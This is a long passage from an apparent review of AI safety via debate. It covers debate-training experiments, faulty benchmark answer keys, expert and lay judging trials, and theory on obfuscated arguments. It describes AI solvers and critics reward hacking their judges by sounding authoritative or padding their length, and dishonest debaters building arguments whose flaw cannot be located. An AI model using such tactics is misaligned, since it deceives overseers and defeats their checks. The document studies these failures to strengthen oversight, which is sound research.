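The other experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came from Google DeepMind in August. Its first author, Zachary Kenton, was also first author of the 2024 study. It used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and did not weaken the debater. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and later surpassed it.

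Without a critic, the solver learned to sound authoritative and to present its work as already approved. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, its verdicts became less related to the truth, and accuracy fell after an early peak. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
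|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The DeepMind researchers say that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the weak judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, so

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This ratio is uncertain because both numbers are small. The 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap if the true-answer peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 34% if the peak were as far above the estimate as the lower end is below it.

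Comparing peaks also makes the method without a critic look better than it would in practice. To stop training at the peak, a developer has to know when accuracy begins to fall, which requires an answer key. Without one, she would probably train past the peak. The researchers therefore consider the stability more important than the two extra points, which seems right. But some of the stability may have another cause. They cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so any hacking by the solver would have taken more steps to appear. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

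In preliminary runs at DeepMind, a critic that did not learn along with the solver was no better than having no critic, but in Gould and colleagues' selection experiment, an unoptimised critic did as well as an optimised one. One explanation for the difference is that training lets a solver discover tricks that work on every question, including tricks against a fixed opponent, whereas selection only picks among answers the model would have written anyway. Gould and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

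The DeepMind researchers also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. These solvers did so at first, but the reward for convincing the judge outweighed the instruction, and they reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. A prompt is therefore not a reliable way to keep a debater dishonest during training.

### Does difficulty explain the disagreement?

The DeepMind researchers attribute part of the difference to saturation, since both the debater and the judge were already close to the best possible performance on MATH. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic has a wrong answer to expose in only one debate out of twenty, which would give the critic an incentive to mislead the judge to win more often. In DeepMind's experiments, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start and about a quarter at the peak, so a critic could often win by finding real errors.

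Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge on the hard problems when its critiques had no word limit. In preliminary runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every question because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals, but not solutions, to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. After that, the game stayed balanced. They think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

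A critic limited to 150 words may not have enough room to explain a subtle mistake. The limit also weakens the claim that debate by itself protects a judge. The debate between solver and critic succeeded with this limit, which the experimenters added after seeing the unrestricted version fail.

The two experiments also differed in their models and training methods. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same models on an easy and a hard set of problems, each with and without a word limit. Saturation is the cause if the critic hacks the judge only on the easy set, and the rules are the cause if it does so wherever there is no limit.

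The strength of the judge also matters. In another test, the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than fifty words. Hacking then began sooner, but letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. A rebuttal had added nothing with the normal judge, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may therefore seem useless in some experiments only because the judge is strong enough without them.

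In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) studied the same problem without debate by training two small models on GSM8K against various judges. In one typical combination, the judge's approval of new answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were hacked less (rank correlation −0.69).

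The size of the judge's lead over the solver did not seem to determine how soon the judge gave way. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead gave way 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as strong as the models they judged, unlike in debate experiments. But Wang's results are a good reason to report how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, as well as how far it trails the debaters.

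### Wrong keys and solved benchmarks

Few problems have a correct answer key and are still too hard for models to solve. Elasky and colleagues abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many of the reference answers were wrong, and found four other collections, including ARC-AGI-1, already saturated.

BigCodeBench shows how a faulty answer key can affect the results of debate experiments. It has 1,140 programming tasks, each with tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct. In early debates on these tasks, the judge approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw the solution alone, so debate seemed to make the judge much worse.

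Elasky and colleagues traced this to the tasks. One task requires a series with one entry for each day in a range, explicitly including both end dates. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten entries, but the tests required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten. The judge approved these programs, but they failed the tests. The judge disagreed with the tests more often when the debaters explained the specification better.

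A faulty test can also reject a program that does exactly what the task asked. A critic who predicts that failure is telling the truth and earns a reward for it. Elasky and colleagues argue that this makes debate more vulnerable to faulty answer keys than methods without a critic are.

They then had AI models review all 1,140 tasks, using the debate transcripts as clues. The models flagged 646 (57%). The most common problem was a specification with more than one reasonable reading, followed by faulty tests and tests that a trivial program could pass. A flag does not prove that a task has an error, but the review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly.

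Problems written by experts also contain such errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) and an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

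By September the hardest tier, Tier 4, was nearly solved. OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, or all but one of the 43 remaining problems. Experimenters thus had about three months when the tier had a corrected answer key and was still hard for the best model. It is still usable with weaker debaters, and a paper that uses it should state which version and which models it used.

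Keeping only the questions that the debater fails can make a saturated benchmark usable again, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with correct keys, of which the debater solves 95%, and 20 with wrong keys. The debater fails 50 of the first group and, if its answers never match the wrong keys, all 20 of the second. Questions with wrong keys then make up 2% of the benchmark but 29% of the selected questions.

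Gould and colleagues used ARC-AGI-1 and first chose questions that their debater answered correctly less than 60% of the time. They then repeated the analysis on questions drawn at random from those it solved at least once in 50 attempts but not every time, and the general pattern of results stayed the same. Requiring at least one correct answer is a sensible precaution against wrong answer keys, but it also discards questions that are too hard for the model.

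### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a correct answer key usually covers only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticises mathematics benchmarks for giving full credit to a model that reaches the right result by faulty steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 996 of 2,100 AI-generated solutions ended in the right answer, but 66 of those (6.6%) scored very low for their reasoning.

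Grading a solution only by its final answer is a modest error in ordinary benchmarks, but in a debate experiment it can cause a correct verdict to be scored as wrong. Suppose a solution contains an invalid step but happens to end in the right number. If a critic points out the step and the judge rejects the solution, the experimenter records the judge's verdict as a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues saw both sides of this problem in trial debates on mathematics. In one, the proposer misread a puzzle about handing out sweets to 25 students and gave the wrong answer, 300, but the critic praised the logic and confirmed the arithmetic. In another, the final answer was right, but it depended on a claim about which sequence gives the maximum, which the critic accepted without checking. Judged by its final answer, the second debate counts as a success, although the critic failed in both. They therefore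 left mathematics out of their May paper. The gains they reported for mathematics in June were also measured by final answers, so they have the same weakness.

Scoring by final answer also makes the judge's job harder. The DeepMind researchers told their judge to decide whether the answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. If the critic exposes a flawed step, the judge still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem to find out. Debate was supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one step the judge could check.

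The alternative is to grade the whole argument, but expert graders are expensive and AI graders make mistakes. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between its automatic grader's scores for proofs and those of experts, but still recommends human experts when much depends on the result. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the grader gave too much credit to solutions that used sophisticated methods or followed the expected structure, even when their central claims were false. A debater could win over an AI judge in the same way, so an answer key from such a grader would tend to share the judge's errors.

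### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this problem. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so style and confidence don't affect the outcome. This is the best available way to establish whether a proof is correct in research mathematics, where no list of answers exists and few people can judge a new proof.

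A debate experiment can use mathematical statements that have a formally checked proof or disproof. The debaters argue in ordinary language about whether a statement is true, and the judge sees only the debate. The experimenter then compares the judge's verdict with the formal result. The question can be as hard as current mathematics allows, and a complete proof may be far too long to fit into the debate.

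However, an argument for a checked theorem can still be invalid. To test whether debate exposes bad reasoning, experimenters need proofs with errors they can locate. They could take a checked proof, replace one intermediate claim with a similar one that they can formally refute, and rewrite the result in ordinary language. One debater then defends the proof and the other attacks it. This applies the construction used in the artificial logic puzzles to real mathematics. The altered step must not be obviously false, and a planted error may be easier to find than the errors mathematicians actually make.

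Requiring formal proofs biases the selection of statements. A statement without a formal proof may be false, unproven or merely tedious to formalise, so it has to stay out of the experiment. The remaining statements come from areas where formal tools already work well, and the debaters may know their proofs from training.

The second is translation, because the formal statement that the program checks may differ from what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that overlooks this convention can be formally true for a reason unrelated to the intended theorem. Someone who reads both versions has to confirm that they match, and should do so before the debates, without knowing which side the formal result favours.

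Outside the experiment, someone with a checked proof may still need help deciding whether the formal statement captures the original question, or whether the theorem is worth having. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes the more general point that, as AI systems take on broader tasks, it becomes harder to design an automatic check that covers everything people care about.

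## Science questions settled by experts

Few scientific questions have an answer that a program can check, so an experimenter who is not a specialist has to rely on specialists. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes having two specialists debate a question whose answer they or their field agree on. One defends that answer, the other defends a false one, and a layperson judges. The experimenter also decides what the judge can check. In a debate about physics, for example, each side might be allowed to quote a sentence or a paragraph from Wikipedia, but only from some pages.

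### Two debates in computer science

Irving and Askell describe two informal trials of this design at OpenAI, both on theoretical computer science. The question in the first was whether the classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately with problem size. BPP is the corresponding class for computers that can make random choices and occasionally err. Most specialists believe the two are equal, but nobody has proved it.

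The debaters could point to a snippet of a Wikipedia definition, but not any page that answered the question. To reduce tells, they wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to other lay judges. Even the layperson in the room chose the liar, after misunderstanding the question. Because the layperson had said so little, the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to correct.

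The second debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some values of a logical formula's variables make it true. The judge could ask questions throughout. Blue, the honest debater, said the time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, *N*. Red said about *N*² steps are enough. For 100 variables, Red's claim means 10,000 steps, while Grover's algorithm, the best general method known, needs about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

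Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia truthfully and lie about everything else. Red claimed that Shor's algorithm solves the problem and made up a description of how it works. The judge admitted that much of it was "over my head". Blue then looked for a step that a layperson could check. In quantum mechanics, every state has an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, which must add up to 1. Blue used the one permitted quotation to establish this. Red's algorithm subtracted an amount from one amplitude and added it to another. If the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6, their squares add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from the first to the second makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to 0.98. Red replied that a later measurement corrects the total, and Blue answered that the laws of physics have to hold before the measurement too.

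All the judges chose Blue, including several who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell say the transcript is an illustration, not data. It shows how one checkable fact can decide a dispute the judge mostly cannot follow. But Red also had to invent an algorithm on the spot, and the judge remarked that someone with a good case would have offered a better argument. An AI arguing dishonestly might not have given that impression.

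### What experts cost

In an earlier debate, the participants could take back moves to produce the best possible transcript, and the debate took many hours. An experimenter who changes the subject may also need to find new debaters or retrain the old ones. Irving and Askell suggest paying more, making the debates enjoyable enough to attract volunteers, or counting knowledge of football and local customs as expertise. Broadening expertise in this way makes debaters easier to find, but the questions are then less like the ones debate is intended for.

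Money helps less with the shortage of experts who can lie well. Having the two debaters swap roles on a second question would at least show whether one of them is simply better at debating.

The answer key is also approximate. The satisfiability question has no proven answer, and Irving and Askell describe its "correctness" as partly a matter of subjective judgement. If the key is whatever the debaters agree on, it will include their mistakes, which can make debate look better than it is. Specialists who take no part in the debates should therefore supply the key, preferably by answering separately before any discussion.

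### Sandwiching

Experts can also supply the correct answers without debating. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022 under the name sandwiching. Carro and colleagues describe its three parties: a non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not be trying to do it properly, and an expert whose answers are the reference. The non-expert works with the AI system under a protocol such as debate. The experimenter then checks how close the non-expert's answers come to the expert's, and whether the non-expert has good reason to be confident in them.

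Suppose laypeople answer 50% of a set of medical questions correctly on their own and 65% after reading debates, while doctors answer 90% correctly. Debate has then closed 15 points of the 40-point gap between laypeople and doctors. The doctors tested should not have written the answer key, because anyone who wrote it would score 100% by definition.

Having experts write an answer key takes much less of their time, because they answer each question once and the experimenter can reuse their answers for any number of protocols and judges. The experts also don't have to lie, because the AI system does that. The graduate science questions that Kenton and colleagues used have this kind of key.

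The design works only while experts know more than the AI system or can establish the right answer given enough time. Where models have surpassed experts, a disagreement between model and expert no longer shows that the model is wrong. Bowman and colleagues also warned that current systems differ in many ways from the future systems that oversight is meant for.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The team used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which confuse most people but have clear answers that some experts find easily. Free-form debates went badly even with clever and motivated judges, because the dishonest debater could avoid a question by calling it ambiguous and changing the subject.

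The team kept changing the rules to stop such tricks. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), the debaters no longer exchange speeches. Each breaks its case into smaller questions with answers, and the debate continues on one of these until it reaches something the judge can decide. Several further rules deal with particular forms of cheating:

- A debater might make only true claims that together suggest something false. The opponent can then choose to debate whether the claims support the answer.
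- A debater might use a vague term and settle on its meaning later. The opponent can put questions to a copy of the debater saved when the term first came up, which doesn't know where the debate went afterwards. People cannot be copied, so a teammate who has read only the earlier part answers instead.
- A debater might keep returning to the same point so that the debate never ends. Choosing where the debate goes next therefore costs a small part of the score.

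Debaters' probability estimates needed a separate scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose number turns out closer wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a logarithmic score, like the one for judges in the story debates. The honest debater then averages about −0.14 and the liar about −0.27, because the liar loses many more points in the rare case where the claim is false.

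Workers from an online recruitment service were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team accepted as judges only those who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which kept out people who might have solved the puzzles themselves.

The team also appointed a "question-definer", who explained what a puzzle meant without seeing the debate or the answer. The question-definer knew no more physics than a judge and so could not give the solution away. A question-definer might have helped in the debate about P and BPP if the judge had asked for an explanation.

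### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Under these rules, a dishonest debater could still build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a very large number that is hard to factor.

The debaters disagree about whether 8,051 is prime. It is not, because it equals 83 × 97. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 89.7, so only 24 primes need to be checked. The dishonest debater argues that 8,051 is prime because 2 does not divide it, 3 does not divide it, and so on up to 89. All 24 steps are true except the one about 83.

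The honest debater uses Fermat's test. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. The remainder for 8,051 is not 1, so 8,051 is not prime. The test doesn't reveal any factor, so the honest debater knows that one of the 24 steps is false but not which one. A judge who checks one step at random has a 4% chance of finding the false one.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint in return. Calculating the remainder takes a dozen squarings and some smaller steps, and the debater can say that one of them must be wrong without knowing which. The judge has two long arguments, and nearly every step she checks in either will be correct.

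With 24 steps she can check them all. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Their dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. An honest debater who always knew which of these claims was false could keep halving the range until only a factor was left, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time.

A debater can construct such an argument for a false claim *F* by choosing a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new statement whose truth nobody knows. Each round doubles the number of parts but leaves exactly one of them false, so the argument has 1,024 parts after ten rounds.

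How much a judge can learn from checking depends on how many flaws a false conclusion requires. If a fraction *f* of the steps is flawed and she checks *k* of them at random, she finds a flaw with probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, ten checks find it about 1% of the time. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the steps were flawed, ten checks of an argument for a false conclusion would find a flaw at least 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

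Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that Fermat's test is easy to carry out and factoring is hard, so finding no error in the test is evidence that its result is right. The honest debater had no similar reply for the physics puzzles. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

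Honest arguments looked the same. Two of them had already reached about 30 questions each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides hardly disagreed at the end points, where the largest difference was roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point, and few laypeople can be that sure of anything in physics.

This evidence consists of constructed examples, with no win rates or count of the judges they fooled. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. According to the same reply, people may be worse at this strategy than AI systems would be, so debates between people may understate its danger. Barnes and Christiano found the strategy's value less clear in free-form debates, because a liar has easier tricks there.

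The reader also suggested debating whether an argument is obfuscated. But an expert may distrust an argument only because she has solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument a layperson could check step by step.

### Why the image games missed it

In the image games, an honest debater who sees the whole picture can always work out which of the opponent's counts is false. With the hidden stories, a debater can do the same by rereading the text. An obfuscated argument works only when the honest debater knows the conclusion but cannot work out all the parts, and experts are often in this position.

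The problem was also absent from the theory behind the first games, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Now that the problem is known, an experimenter can build a synthetic task around it, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking the debaters whether the product is prime. The experimenter knows the answer by construction and can set the difficulty by choosing the number of digits. It took a realistic task to discover the problem, but testing solutions on a synthetic one may be cheaper.

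### Two theoretical replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They ask for a protocol in which the honest debater does only moderately more work than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol must also require only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task.

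Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having a lawyer read every draft during training would be far too expensive. Instead, one debater writes out the reasoning behind the draft, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, such protocols exist for tasks solvable in a moderate number of steps. Some of their protocols allow for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions.

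The proof requires the debaters to write out their reasoning so that a patient person could check all of it. For 8,051, the dishonest debater would have to write down all 24 divisions, and the honest debater could find the false one. Nobody could write out the list of divisions for RSA-2048. The protocol therefore excludes obfuscated arguments by allowing only arguments short enough to write in full.

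*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, explains why this is a serious restriction. An AI system may have a short line of reasoning that it can check itself, while the version a person could check has far too many steps to write out. The debaters then have to explore the long version by repeatedly splitting the question into parts, and natural ways of doing this bring back the obfuscated arguments.

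In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate for this case. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then challenges the estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

If the prover claims that 8,051 is prime, an honest estimator can give each of the 24 steps in the argument a probability of 23/24, or about 96%. These estimates allow for one false step, so the estimator need not accept the conclusion. To beat them, the prover would have to know which steps are true, and therefore where the flaw is, so a long argument doesn't help a prover who doesn't know this.

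The same caution can prevent the protocol from establishing a true claim. If all 24 steps were true and the conclusion needed every one of them, an estimator could still give each a 96% probability, and errors this small are hard to expose. The protocol therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. It is unclear how many scientific questions have stable arguments. Also, proving that the estimator has an efficient strategy does not show that training would find it.

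An experimenter could look for such arguments in existing questions without running any debates. She could ask experts to write out their reasons for an answer, then change one step at a time and see how often the conclusion no longer follows.

### Scientific claims before lay judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported how well lay judges did on their 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

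To measure beliefs, the experimenters first asked each participant which of two general statements about the topic was true, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one assigned consultant, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

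Two more groups read a debate and answered again, then discussed it with other people or with AI models. Their answers before the discussion therefore test the same thing. The last group to read debates then answered a different question on the same topic. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
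|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main result, in the first row, is a gain of 16 points (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), but part of it may be luck. This group started at 41% correct, which is worse than guessing, and people who start out wrong can only improve when they change their minds. If the 23 people who switched had been a random selection of the group, about 13 or 14 of them would have switched to the right answer, but 19 did. Debate probably helped, but by less than 16 points.

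Combining the first three rows gives a better estimate. Of 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it, a gain of about 10 points. In total, 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, and chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split. However, all the debates came from ten topics, so the gain might differ considerably on others.

The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The final scores of 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy are not significantly different (p ≈ 0.24). The gains differ more clearly (p ≈ 0.03), but that p-value is not corrected for multiple tests and depends on the debate group's low starting score. Consultants were also assigned an answer to defend, so always believing them would have scored 50%. Confidence rose notably, from 57 to 73 points out of 100 after consultancy, although accuracy did not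 rise, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

### Did the benefit carry over?

Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a debate appears to transfer to related questions. For example, someone who has read about American policy on supersonic flights should also do better on a question about an air accident in 2000. Such transfer would be very useful in practice, because one debate could improve many later judgements.

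The evidence is in the fourth row, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the corrected p-value is 1.0, and the 95% interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing. This group also answered one question before the debate and a different one after it. If the second question was a little easier, the score would have risen without any debate. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group answered the second question without reading a debate.

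Carro and colleagues also note that the final score was almost the same as in the first group, which had debated and answered the same question. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with both a complete transfer of the benefit and none. An experiment would need about 625 people in each of two groups, one with a debate and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50.6% to 58.4%. The transfer group had 89. The claim may well be true, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

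### The missing experts

Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves. No specialist checked either set. In the general pair on 3D printing, the statement labeled true is that the technology has made it possible to fabricate human organs, and the one labeled false is that this has not been achieved yet. The answer depends on whether printed tissue counts as an organ, and a specialist might well choose the statement labeled false. One specialist per topic could have checked the ten pairs and marked such cases.

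The rules also made lying harder than necessary. Each debater had to keep to both a general position and a specific one, so a debater who misdescribed American aviation policy also had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Its opponent could answer by mentioning Concorde, which many judges will have heard of. The lie would have been harder to catch if the debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and misstated only the policy.

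Most of the pairs depend on a fact that someone either knows or doesn't, such as how much energy a fusion experiment released. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are simple in structure and don't require a long chain of reasoning. Obfuscated arguments therefore had little chance to appear, and the results don't show how lay judges would handle them.

### AI judges on the same claims

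The experimenters also gave the debates to AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, most of these judges knew the answers already.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
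| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2 improved, so the paper's title is too sweeping in saying that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. The most striking change was in the smallest model, Gemma, which went from judging fairly well to guessing. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments and too quick to abandon correct answers.

To make the AI judges more like the people, the experimenters instructed them to hold a right or a wrong general belief. The judges' accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other large models hardly changed. But the experimenters had told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its false belief may have been unconvinced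 or may have been playing its assigned role.

Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of the questions correctly before reading anything, while people were right less than 60% of the time even after a debate. Because people and AI judges started from such different positions, the experiment cannot show that people are better at judging debates. A layperson who only wanted the answer would have done better to ask a model directly, at least on questions where the model has no incentive to mislead.

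## Ethics and publicly contested questions

On many moral questions, no group of specialists has an answer that everyone else would accept. A philosopher can explain which arguments about eating meat are valid, but other philosophers weigh them differently, and a layperson has no obvious reason to defer to one philosopher over another. Judges also start with firm opinions about eating meat, whereas few people have an opinion about mirror life. The judges' disagreement about meat may not come from ignorance or haste, so it could persist after everyone has learned the facts and thought hard about them.

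In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose a standard for such questions. The right answer is the one a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, she had access to all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, though philosophers usually use the term for a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together after she has adjusted each to the other.

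No experiment can observe reflective equilibrium, because nobody has the unlimited time and knowledge it requires. In any shorter exercise, someone has to choose which biases to point out and which arguments to present first. If different orders lead the same person to different conclusions, she may have no single equilibrium to find. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for humans. They also propose debate as a way to approximate reflective equilibrium, so an experimenter would need some other way to reach it to find out how close debate comes.

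Some disagreements between people and cultures will probably persist even at reflective equilibrium. An AI system that recognises such a disagreement can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or wait for people to deliberate further. Waiting is not always possible. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to steer left or right. But an experimenter can at least let the judge answer that the question depends on a disagreement about values. Forcing the judge to choose between two answers produces a verdict even where none is justified.

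### Facts, values and tastes

Suppose a city has to decide whether to close its schools during an epidemic. Researchers may be able to answer the factual question of how much closing them would slow the disease, even if the public is divided. How much lost schooling is acceptable to prevent a given amount of illness is a question of value. It has no answer key, but some verdicts are clearly faulty, such as one that changes because a report counts survivors instead of deaths. The choice of a mural for the schools when they reopen is a matter of taste.

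| Question | What the experimenter can know | What she can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | The answer | Accuracy |
| Value question with partial constraints | That some verdicts, or combinations of verdicts, are wrong | How often the judge violates the constraints |
| Matter of taste | What people prefer | Persuasion, and whether people later regret the choice |

People may call all three "controversial", but a result about disputed facts doesn't show that debate works for questions of value.

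### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject where people have strong opinions but scientific articles supply the answers. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

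The 68 judges were recruited from a survey of 650 people. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges called a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges had to rely on what it told them about these sources. There were 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

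| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Difference between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for sceptics (last column), but that gap comes mainly from the effect of consultancy. When a mainstream judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge stayed right in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust health authorities are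 also slower to trust an AI adviser. Neither the 4.7-point advantage (p = 0.2) nor the difference in debate's advantage between the groups (p = 0.13) is statistically significant.

Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were a selected group with practice. The judges did the consultancies first, and the experimenters then chose 51 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started with almost the same accuracy as the full group, but people who reason well may also gain more from a discussion.

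Sceptical and mainstream judges started with similar accuracy, so the beliefs they were recruited for seem to have made little difference to their answers. Some of the claims, such as one about antibody levels in men and women, have little to do with whether vaccines work. A mask sceptic might even get the claim about cloth masks right because of her scepticism. The experiment suggests that debate can help people with strong opinions about a subject, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps when those opinions lead people to the wrong answer.

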